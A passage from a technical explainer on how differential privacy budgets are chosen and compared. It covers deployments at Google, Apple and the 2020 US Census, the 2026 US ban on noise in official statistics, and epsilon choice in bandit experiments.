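The Chrome figure looks very weak beside the others because it is the sum of 48 half-hourly reports at about 0.53 each. LinkedIn's 34.9 is also a sum, over all the queries one analyst may make in a month, each with an epsilon of 0.15. The two Wikipedia releases have the same epsilon, but the guarantee for the older data is stronger because it covers ten times as many page views.

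A change of unit can also make a budget look tighter than it is. Google tested its method for publishing trending searches at an epsilon of 6 per user, then launched it at an epsilon of 2 for each user's contribution to one search query. A user who contributes to four queries therefore has a total epsilon of 8, although Khavkin and Toch describe the change from 6 to 2 as stronger protection.

Mozilla's browser statistics, LinkedIn's post analytics and a Google model that selects text on Android phones all use DP, but Khavkin and Toch could not find an epsilon for any of them in their survey, so their privacy budgets can't be compared. For some other systems, Khavkin and Toch had to infer the privacy unit from the surrounding text.

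### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as a person types. Google trains the keyboard's language model by federated learning. Each participating phone downloads the current model, trains it on what its owner has typed, and sends back only the changes. A server combines the changes from many phones, adds noise, and starts the next round. The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, builds on the tree mechanism.

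| Language | ρ | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.0143 | 0.99 |
| Spanish (Latin America) | 0.0143 | 0.99 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 0.15 | 3.42 |
| English (US) | 0.25 | 4.80 |
| German (Germany) | 0.48 | 6.83 |

*Next-word models at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, from Khavkin and Toch.*

Google states its guarantees in zero-concentrated DP, whose single parameter ρ is smaller for stronger privacy. Comparing the models by ρ is safer than comparing them by epsilon, because the survey's epsilons do not all seem to come from the same conversion. For plain Gaussian noise, an exact conversion gives almost the same epsilons as the survey for Portuguese and Spanish, but about 4.5 for English and 6.4 for German.

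Each epsilon most likely covers everything that one phone contributes to one model, because accounting for DP-FTRL normally covers a whole training run. Khavkin and Toch list the privacy unit as one device per 24 hours, which could suggest a budget that renews daily. But they also describe a timer that makes a phone wait, for example 24 to 72 hours, before it can take part again, and this wait limits how many rounds one phone can influence.

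The period a privacy budget covers affects how Gboard compares with other systems. The survey ranks Gboard's English model, with a budget of 4.8, as less private than Google Shopping's page-view counts, with a budget of 1. But the Shopping budget covers one user for one day, so it adds up to 7 for a person who uses the service daily for a week.

Values of ρ add across training runs, so four runs on the same phones at 0.25 each total 1. By the standard conversion, epsilon rises from about 5.0 for one run to 10.6 for four.

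Another Gboard system looks for words that people type but that aren't in the keyboard's vocabulary. Each phone randomises its reports at an epsilon of 10 per word, for up to 60 words in 60 days. Google then adds noise to the combined counts, which for US English have an epsilon of 0.315 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Someone who sees only the counts can therefore learn far less about one person than someone who intercepts that person's reports.

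### Apple's telemetry

Apple uses the local model to learn how people use its devices, so each device randomises the data before sending them. The privacy unit is one event, such as typing one emoji.

| What Apple counts | Epsilon | Most events a day |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 4 | 1 |
| New words typed | 8 | 2 |
| Search suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 |
| Choices about playing videos automatically | 8 | 2 |
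| Types of health data people record | 2 | 1 |

*Settings from 2017, from Khavkin and Toch.*

A person who triggers every permitted report has a total epsilon of 54 a day if each epsilon covers one event, or 30 if it covers a whole day's events. The budget renews daily in both cases. Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software in 2017 and found that an earlier version allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day across four uses, also with daily renewal.

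A simplified version of the emoji count shows why Apple would want such large values. Each device sends a list of bits, one per emoji, with a 1 for the emoji its owner used. Switching to another emoji changes two bits, so the device applies randomised response to each bit with half of epsilon, which flips 12% of the bits at an epsilon of 4. After correction, the count for each emoji has noise with a standard deviation of

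√(n · e^(ε/2)) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)

With 100 million devices and an epsilon of 4, the noise in each emoji's count has a standard deviation of about 4,300. That is an error of 0.4% for an emoji that a million people used, but an emoji that 4,000 people used is indistinguishable from one that nobody used. At an epsilon of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 200,000, enough to make the ranking of popular emoji unreliable as well. A trusted data holder could publish the same counts at an epsilon of 4 with a standard deviation below 1.

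Across the deployments they studied, Khavkin and Toch likewise found that epsilon was significantly higher in the local model than in the central one.

### Missing baselines

Companies rarely publish how accurate their systems would be without noise. The survey lists no accuracy figures for the Gboard models. It quotes Google's statement that the Android text-selection project produced a "significantly better model", but a model can improve on its predecessor and still be less accurate than a non-private one. For Apple's telemetry, no true counts exist because nobody collects the unrandomised data.

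A product that stays in use at a given epsilon is presumably accurate enough for its owner. Its continued use doesn't show that a smaller epsilon would have made it too inaccurate, or that the people whose data it uses have enough protection. Khavkin and Toch found no system that let people set their own epsilon.

### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau had to settle its privacy budget largely in public. From 1990 to 2010 it had relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between records at random. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, recounts that the bureau then discovered how easily someone could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. It tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy because it prevented the attack while keeping the statistics most useful. The new statistics were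 still less accurate than the 2010 figures, and everyone who used them could now see the error.

The Census Bureau ran its 2010 records through its new differential privacy system and published the results for comparison. Early tests alarmed many users, and Alabama sued to block the method. A version from April 2021 had a total epsilon of 12.2. The bureau aimed for the largest racial or ethnic group's published share to be within five percentage points of its true share at least 95% of the time, in any area with 500 or more people.

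In June 2021, after further comments, the bureau raised the total epsilon to 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing units, at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit was one person's or one housing unit's record. The total covered only the tables that states use to redraw voting districts, and later tables from the same census increased it. Alabama's case ended without a ban, and states drew their maps with the noisy data. The bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress.

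Data users argued for more accuracy and got it, which weakened the privacy guarantee. The factor e^ε is about 200,000 at ε = 12.2 and 330 million at ε = 19.61, so neither total is much of a worst-case limit on its own. The bureau described its settings as "primarily policy-driven". Its comparison with 2010 was unusually informative for a deployed system, although swapping had already altered some of the 2010 tables.

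### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned differential privacy in future official statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), applies to all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The order's stated primary objective is accurate and objective information. The agencies may not add noise to their figures. They must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

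The order does not regulate how companies, hospitals or researchers train models. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), it also does not affect existing publications, and outside researchers who use the bureau's secure data centres may still add noise to their own results. For new official products, however, the ban extends to swapping and synthetic data.

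The order rules out DP without naming it. Without randomness, an algorithm always gives the same output for the same data. If two neighbouring datasets produce different outputs, each output has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under the other, which no finite epsilon permits unless delta is 1. For example, rounding to the nearest ten turns a count of 24 into 20 and a count of 25 into 30, so someone who knows about the other 24 people can tell whether the last one is in the data.

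Brookings' *What’s the noise?* reports that supporters of the order consider coarsening more transparent and easier to understand than adding noise. This view has some merit, because a range such as 20 to 29 is vague but true, whereas a noisy count of 27 may be wrong, and a small town cannot tell by how much. The same noise also matters more in a town of 500 than in a city of a million. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a Commerce spokesperson argues that indiscriminate noise undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked.

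Replacing noise with rounding can increase error. Rounding a count to the nearest ten produces an error with a standard deviation of about 2.9, which is larger than that of Laplace noise on a single count at any epsilon above 0.49. A census, however, has to divide its privacy budget among a great many counts. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* says that the 2020 census method allowed more detailed tables and let the Census Bureau report the method's effect on data quality more openly than before.

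In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers, Dwork (2026) argues that the order will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. One example shows how publishing only totals for pairs of firms can still reveal how many employees each firm has. In one county, the towns of North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the totals are 47 employees in North Bend, 40 in South Bend, 60 in brewing, 27 in bottling, and 50 at the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler together. Subtracting the bottling total from North Bend's total shows that the North Bend brewery has 20 more employees than the South Bend bottler. Since those two firms have 50 between them, the brewery has 35 and the bottler 15, and the other two firms' figures can be calculated from the town totals.

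The agencies could round these totals more coarsely or withhold one, but a business planning to open there would then know less about the local market. Dwork helped invent differential privacy and is hardly a neutral judge of it, but the arithmetic is correct. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) reports that even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the order. The association expects the greatest losses in small places, and Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people.

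### Statistics published since the ban

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's main yearly source of local data. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no date yet for the 2025 results because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the commerce secretary to resolve the problem. The bureau published the one-year figures on October 29 with a press kit, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026).

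An October notice from the Census Bureau (2026) limits those figures to places with at least 65,000 people for the main tables and 20,000 for a shorter set. Smaller places depend on figures that pool five years of answers. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release those in January 2027.

Bureau leaders have said they are not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*, but it is less clear how much detail the products will keep. The bureau plans to move the community survey fully to the new methods by 2029 and to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. John Abowd, who led the bureau's adoption of DP as chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. A new administration could still revoke the order before the 2030 count.

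## Choosing a privacy budget for a sequential decision system

Choosing an epsilon for differential privacy (DP) is harder when a system learns and makes decisions over repeated rounds, because the operator must also decide how much of a person's history the privacy budget covers and how long the budget has to last.

Suppose a health app sends each of 2,000 users one of five exercise reminders a day for 50 days, which makes 100,000 rounds. The reward is 1 if the user exercises that day and 0 otherwise. The best reminder works 60% of the time and the other four work 50% of the time, so each of those has a gap of 0.1. The operator keeps the rewards secret but gives outside researchers the log of who received which reminder. As Azize and colleagues set out for private bandits in the central model, the best achievable regret is of order

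Σ log T / min(Δ, ε)

where the sum runs over the four inferior reminders and ε protects a single reward. With constants dropped, that is about 460 lost workouts at any epsilon of at least 0.1. Sending reminders at random would lose 8,000.

| Epsilon per reward | Formula above | Exact leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 460 | 524 |
| 0.02 | 2,300 | 2,360 |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 4,660 |

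*Expected lost workouts. The last column is the lower bound based on d_ε, for success rates of 0.6 and 0.5.*

The simple formula is accurate when epsilon is small but misleading near the point where privacy starts to affect the bound. At an epsilon of 0.1, the formula gives no increase over the non-private value, but the exact bound is already more than twice that value.

### One reward or one user

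Each user supplies 50 rewards. If the operator must protect a user's whole exercise record at an epsilon of 1, basic composition allows an epsilon of 0.02 per reward, and regret rises to about 2,300 workouts. Promising an epsilon of 1 per reward instead reduces regret to about 460 workouts, but raises each user's total epsilon to 50. Advanced composition would allow about 0.028 per reward at a delta of 10⁻⁵, but only if no two rewards from one user enter the same noisy total. The operator cannot rely on that condition, because algorithms that work in long phases add up many days of rewards at once.

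A longer horizon helps only if it brings in new people. If the app keeps learning from the same 2,000 users for 500 days, each reward can use an epsilon of only 0.002, and regret is about 27,600, or 2.8% of the million rounds. If 20,000 users take part for 50 days each, the number of rounds is the same but regret is about 2,760.

Limiting each user's contributions matters most when a few people use a system far more than others. Suppose 19,000 users supply five rewards each and ten users supply 500 each. Protecting the ten heavy users at an epsilon of 1 leaves an epsilon of 0.002 for each reward, and the formula gives a regret of 23,000, which is worse than sending reminders at random. If the algorithm learns from at most five rewards per user, it discards 5% of the data but can use an epsilon of 0.2 for each remaining reward, and regret falls below 500.

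A limit can also help when everyone contributes equally, if the operator uses the privacy budget early. The app could learn from only each user's first ten rewards, at an epsilon of 0.1 each, and then send everyone the winning reminder for the other 40 days. The formula gives about 5,800 rewards to find the best of five reminders, and the first ten days supply 20,000. Regret returns to about 460 at the same user-level epsilon of 1. The constants may make the required number of rewards several times larger, and the app would no longer detect if a different reminder started to work better.

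Renewing the budget avoids that problem by weakening the guarantee. If a user-level epsilon of 1 renews daily, the app can learn from every reward at that epsilon, but each user's total reaches 50 after 50 days. Deleting old rewards doesn't reduce this total, because the researchers already have the log that depends on them. The operator should therefore state both the daily epsilon and the total over the longest time a user can take part.

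### Starting from the largest acceptable loss

If the operator can accept 1,000 lost workouts, solving 46/ε = 1,000 gives an epsilon of about 0.046 per reward. Solving for epsilon this way is reliable when the distribution of the error is known exactly. *Differential Privacy: An Estimation Theory-Based Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2015) applies the method to published statistics, deriving epsilon from the width of a confidence interval and the confidence level. A count with Laplace noise that must be within 10 of the truth 95% of the time needs an epsilon of at least ln(20)/10, or about 0.3.

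For a trained model, the available bounds are usually loose, so analysts who rely on them choose a larger epsilon than the task needs. *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) tested this on two datasets of 100,000 records, one for predicting the popularity of Twitter posts and one for detecting malicious network activity. Solving the theoretical bounds for epsilon gave far larger values than searching for one that worked. The theorem for private gradient descent gave no meaningful guarantee with that much data. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy in Data Analysis* (2022) tries to avoid the problem by estimating how epsilon affects the particular model.

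For the app, simulating the actual algorithm with invented rewards and several plausible gaps would be safer than inverting a formula without constants, and it would use none of the privacy budget. The operator could then choose epsilon from a graph of regret against epsilon. The US Census Bureau used such graphs to choose an epsilon for a product that came before the 2020 census. According to Census researchers quoted in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022), the value was far higher than the inventors of DP had envisioned. A graph of accuracy against epsilon doesn't show what the lost privacy is worth.

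### Starting from a level of protection

In 2011 Jaewoo Lee and Chris Clifton proposed choosing epsilon by capping how certain an attacker may become that someone is in the data. If an attacker starts at 10% and must not get above 20%, the odds may rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so epsilon is ln 2.25, or 0.81. Using this epsilon as the app's user-level limit and spreading it evenly over 50 days leads to about 2,800 lost workouts. The operator then has to accept that loss, recruit more users or drop the project.

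Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, object that discovering someone's participation may be harmless, so limiting that discovery does not necessarily limit harm. A better limit would apply to discovering what users want to hide, such as whether they exercised.

NIST's final guidelines (Special Publication 800-226, March 2025) do not prescribe an epsilon. They place epsilon and the privacy unit at the top of a pyramid whose lower layers include correct algorithms, secure software and control over access to the raw data. A small epsilon gives little protection if one of those layers fails, for example if the app's staff can read every user's exercise record.

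### Weighing costs against benefits

Hsu and colleagues put a price on the harm. Let E be the cost a person can expect from a study even without taking part, for instance because an insurer might learn about their smoking in some other way. Under pure DP, taking part raises that expected cost by at most (e^ε − 1)E. If the analyst pays each of N participants this amount from a budget B, then

(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B

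and epsilon and N must also be large enough for the accuracy the analyst wants. Under approximate DP, each payment rises by δ times the cost of full exposure.

The main example estimates a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, on a budget of $30,000. The accuracy bound requires about 20,000 people and an epsilon of at least 0.0083. In one scenario, participants fear the release of their film ratings, which would cost them $2,500 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening even if they don't take part. Their expected cost without taking part, E, is therefore $0.25, and the budget allows any epsilon up to about 2.0. This leaves a wide range to choose from, and the upper limit depends on a guess about the chance of release. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be about 0.48. For smokers who fear a $1,274 rise in premiums and see a 20% chance of discovery even if they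 don't take part, E is about $255, and no epsilon meets both the accuracy and budget requirements.

Some of the conclusions also depend on the accuracy bound. In another example, 1,000 students each accept at most $10 of expected harm, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that the study is not feasible. But their bound gives no accuracy guarantee for 1,000 students even without noise. The actual sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points. The $10 limit allows an epsilon of 0.59, at which Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The estimate would be within five points of the true value more than 99% of the time.

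They also calculate that a private study of film ratings could cost $40 in compensation, compared with $575 for a non-private one that needs far fewer people. This comparison assumes that the non-private study exposes one participant in 500, and it leaves out payment for 20,000 people's time. They call their model of the non-private study crude.

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) argue that a statistical agency should choose the epsilon at which the value of the accuracy lost to slightly more privacy equals the value of the privacy gained. Hsu and colleagues count only the analyst and the paid participants, but Abowd and Schmutte count all users of the statistics and everyone in the data, because people cannot refuse to take part in a census. They acknowledge that too little is known about how much people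 would pay for either privacy or accuracy.

Their rule needs only two prices for the app. Suppose a lost workout costs $1 and E is $0.25 per user. With a user-level epsilon of ε spread evenly over 50 days, the total cost in dollars is about

2,300/ε + 500 · (e^ε − 1)

The first term is the lost workouts and the second is the limit on added harm to 2,000 users. Their total is lowest at an epsilon of about 1.2. The best epsilon falls to 0.52 if E is ten times larger and rises to 2.2 if E is ten times smaller. A rough estimate of harm is therefore enough to rule out an epsilon of 0.01 or 10, but not to choose between 0.5 and 2.

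### Fixing accuracy and spending the least epsilon

Ligett and colleagues consider products that must meet a strict accuracy requirement and should be as private as that requirement allows. A simple approach is to train a private model at a small epsilon, check its accuracy privately, and double epsilon until a model passes. Every failed model and every check uses some of the privacy budget.

The noise-reduction method reduces both privacy losses. It adds a little noise to the data summaries or the model's coefficients, then keeps adding noise to produce increasingly private versions. The analyst looks at the noisiest version first and works back towards the least noisy. Each noisier version is post-processing of a less noisy one, so all the versions seen so far together use only as much epsilon as the last one seen. A noisy threshold test stops the search at the first version that is accurate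 enough. The test's privacy loss does not add up over the versions that fail, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of epsilons on the list.

| Largest permitted excess loss | Epsilon with noise reduction | Epsilon with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.075 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

*Average results on the Twitter data, converted from the e^ε values that Ligett and colleagues report. Excess loss is on the training records.*

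Testing the models used more of the privacy budget than producing them. The final epsilon depends on the data, so the analyst can't guarantee a value in advance. If no version meets the accuracy target, the algorithm releases the exact model with no privacy protection. An operator who uses this method needs to set a maximum epsilon and accept that the model may miss the target.

In a sequential system, the operator also can't redo earlier decisions with a different epsilon. If too much noise makes the app send poor reminders for a week, raising epsilon afterward cannot recover the lost workouts. The operator could check progress privately and raise epsilon midway, but each check would use some of the budget, and later rewards would have weaker protection.

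### Unknown gaps

To find the epsilon at which privacy starts to matter, the operator needs to know the gaps between the reminders' success rates, which the system is meant to discover. The operator could estimate them with a pilot that sends each reminder 1,000 times. Without noise, the standard error of the difference between two success rates would be about 0.022, small enough to detect a gap of 0.1. At an epsilon of 0.02 per reward, Laplace noise adds an error of 0.1 to that difference, as large as the gap. The pilot would also lose about 400 workouts and use part of each participant's privacy budget.

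Past experiments on other people, if their results are already public, may suggest typical gaps without using any of the privacy budget. The operator can also decide on the smallest gap worth finding, as designers of clinical trials do when they choose a sample size. If epsilon per reward is below every gap, the formula depends only on epsilon, the number of options and log T, so the operator can estimate the regret without knowing the gaps.

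### Random exploration as protection

Some bandit algorithms already act at random part of the time, and that randomness can itself provide DP. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) uses it to limit what a displayed item reveals about the person who sees it. In the paper's example, an online bookshop sorts customers into segments, such as fantasy readers, and learns which recommendation each segment clicks most. If the shop always showed that recommendation, a third-party tracker that can see the page could infer the customer's segment.

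With a certain exploration probability, the shop instead shows one of its K items picked at random. This is randomised response with K possible answers, and it satisfies DP at a given ε when

exploration probability = K / (K − 1 + e^ε)

| Epsilon | Exploration, 2 items | Exploration, 8 items | Highest belief from a 20% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 99% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 92% | 29.2% |
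| 1 | 54% | 82% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 30% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5% | 97.4% |

*The last column is how sure the tracker can become of a customer's segment after seeing one item. Beliefs from Ponte and Ferecatu, exploration probabilities calculated from the formula.*

The guarantee does not cover clicks, so a tracker that sees a customer click on a fantasy novel learns more than the limits in the table. The displayed items can also reveal earlier visitors' clicks, just as published treatments can reveal earlier patients' outcomes. To prevent this kind of leak, a shop has to add noise to its click totals.

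Protecting the displayed item lowers total reward much more than protecting the rewards does. Suppose the best reminder in the health app differed between types of user, and the operator wanted to hide each user's type at an epsilon of 1 per reminder. With five reminders to choose from, the app would have to explore 74% of the time, which loses about 5,950 workouts. Protecting each reward at the same epsilon loses about 460. The loss from protecting the displayed item also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does with any private context.

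Some items may be more sensitive than others, but Ponte and Ferecatu show that giving the more sensitive ones a smaller epsilon raises the regret bound for the whole experiment. With three items at epsilons of 0.5, 1 and 2, the shop has to explore 70% of the time, compared with 32% if all three have an epsilon of 2.

### Constant and dynamic spending

Ponte and Ferecatu compare two ways to allocate an experiment's privacy budget. They define the budget as the largest epsilon any visitor gets, because each visitor appears only once in an experiment. A returning visitor would use more. The constant strategy gives every visitor the same epsilon. The dynamic strategy explores a lot at first, when the shop has most to learn, then explores less, which raises epsilon until it reaches the budget.

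The dynamic strategy follows a standard non-private schedule, which explores with probability (K log t/t)^(1/3) for visitor t and has regret of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). Because the schedule explores at random, it satisfies DP at some epsilon for each visitor, so privacy doesn't change the order of regret as long as epsilon stays below the budget. With two items, epsilon reaches 2.7 by the 10,000th visitor, 3.5 by the 100,000th and 4.2 by the millionth. At an epsilon of 4.2, a tracker's belief can rise from 20% to 94%.

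Even without privacy, the schedule's regret with two items and a million visitors is on the order of 30,000, while the best bandit algorithms guarantee about 1,400, ignoring constants. A privacy budget of 1 stops the exploration rate from falling after about 50 visitors, and a budget of 3 stops it after about 24,000. The rate then stays constant, so regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

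The dynamic strategy protects early visitors more than later ones. An ordinary A/B test is the extreme case. During the test, everyone sees a random item, which reveals nothing about them. Afterwards, everyone sees the winner for their segment, and if the winners differ between segments, this violates differential privacy at any finite epsilon.

Ponte and Ferecatu simulated both strategies using click rates from a business school's website, where 32.4% of visitors clicked on one version of a page and 29.5% on the other. Over a million visitors, always showing the better version would bring in 324,000 clicks, and choosing at random would bring in 14,500 fewer. The exploration required at a constant epsilon of 1 would lose about 7,800 clicks, and at an epsilon of 3 about 1,400. In the simulations, the constant strategy did best at an intermediate budget. With a larger budget, it explored too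 little and could settle on the worse page. The dynamic strategy improved as the budget grew, then leveled off. With 100,000 visitors or more, it did significantly better than the constant strategy.

A second simulation used data from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, with two, four or eight items. With more items, the constant strategy was less likely to get worse at large budgets, because the same epsilon then requires more exploration.

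### The privacy elasticity of regret

To find the best budget, Ponte and Ferecatu calculate the percentage change in the regret bound when epsilon rises by 1%. For the constant strategy, the bound is

T · K/(K − 1 + e^ε) + 4 · √( 2T log T · (K − 1 + e^ε) )

The first term is the loss from exploring, which falls as epsilon rises. The second is the loss from choosing the wrong item after too little exploration, which grows with epsilon. With two items and 100,000 visitors, the elasticity of the bound is about −0.5 at an epsilon of 1, so a 1% larger budget lowers the bound by about 0.5%. The elasticity is about +1.5 at an epsilon of 4 and zero at 2.7, where the bound is lowest.

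| Visitors | Best constant epsilon, 2 items | Best constant epsilon, 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

*Calculated from the bound above.*

For the dynamic strategy, the elasticity is never positive. It becomes zero once the budget is large enough to last through the whole experiment.

These values are only a rough guide because the bound assumes that every mistake loses a whole click, whereas a mistake on the business school's website loses 0.029 clicks on average. With 100,000 visitors, the lowest value of the bound is about 36,800 lost clicks, but showing every visitor the worse page would lose only 2,900. The simulations support the general shape of the curve more than the exact location of its minimum.

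### A budget for the whole firm

A customer may take part in many experiments, and a tracker can combine data from them. Ponte and Ferecatu therefore set a firm-wide privacy budget that the experiments' combined budgets cannot exceed. They allocate it to the experiments where a little more epsilon lowers the regret bound most, until the marginal gains are equal or the budget runs out. They also choose the constant or dynamic strategy for each experiment.

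They tested this in simulations based on 78 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS. Most compared two options, and the number of visitors per experiment ranged from 69,000 to 149 million, with an average of 21 million. The firm-wide privacy budgets ran from 0.01 to 500. Allocating the budget by marginal gain often brought in substantially more clicks than splitting it equally, with the largest advantage at budgets of about 5 to 20. With very small budgets neither method could learn much, and with very large ones both came close to the best possible result.

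An equal split of 20 gives each experiment an epsilon of 0.26, so a two-option experiment explores 87% of the time. By the elasticity formula, the best epsilon for a constant strategy with two options and 21 million visitors is about 4.4, and a budget of 20 could give only four such experiments that much. Giving some experiments a larger share is therefore better for clicks, but it also concentrates the privacy risk. A customer who joins eight experiments has a total epsilon of about 2 under the equal split. Under an uneven split, that total could be close to 20 if the eight include the experiments with the largest budgets.

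### Who should choose

A larger epsilon brings a shop more clicks but exposes its customers to more risk. An operator who ignores the users' term in the app's cost formula would raise the user-level epsilon to 5, where the regret formula levels off. The limit on each user's added harm would then rise from about $0.57 to $37. Compensating users, as Hsu and colleagues describe, would make the operator count that cost, but websites rarely pay people for the use of their data.

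Ponte and Ferecatu argue that a firm and a policymaker can agree on the constant budget with the lowest regret. Neither has a reason to set epsilon higher, because reducing it to that level improves both privacy and performance. Reducing it further improves privacy but worsens performance, so their interests diverge. With two items and 100,000 visitors, the agreed epsilon would be 2.7, which lets a tracker's belief rise from 20% to 79%. A policymaker who puts any value on privacy itself would choose a smaller epsilon.

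A private firm can choose more privacy than is best for society. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) models a firm that buys the right to use people's data and sells statistics that everyone can then read. The firm can charge only the customer who values accuracy most, because the others use the published statistics for free. It therefore buys too little data use, and the statistics are less accurate than would be best for society. This result does not carry over to a recommender, whose operator keeps the benefit of accuracy and usually pays nothing for the data.

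The conflict is smaller in a clinical trial, because patients bear both harms. Adding noise gives more of them the worse medicine, and reducing it exposes more of their medical history. Patients' representatives or an ethics committee could reasonably weigh these harms. For a shop or an advertising system, a regulator or another body that answers to users has a stronger claim to set the maximum user-level epsilon and the period it covers. The operator, who knows the algorithm and the traffic, can then decide how to divide that budget among experiments and over time.
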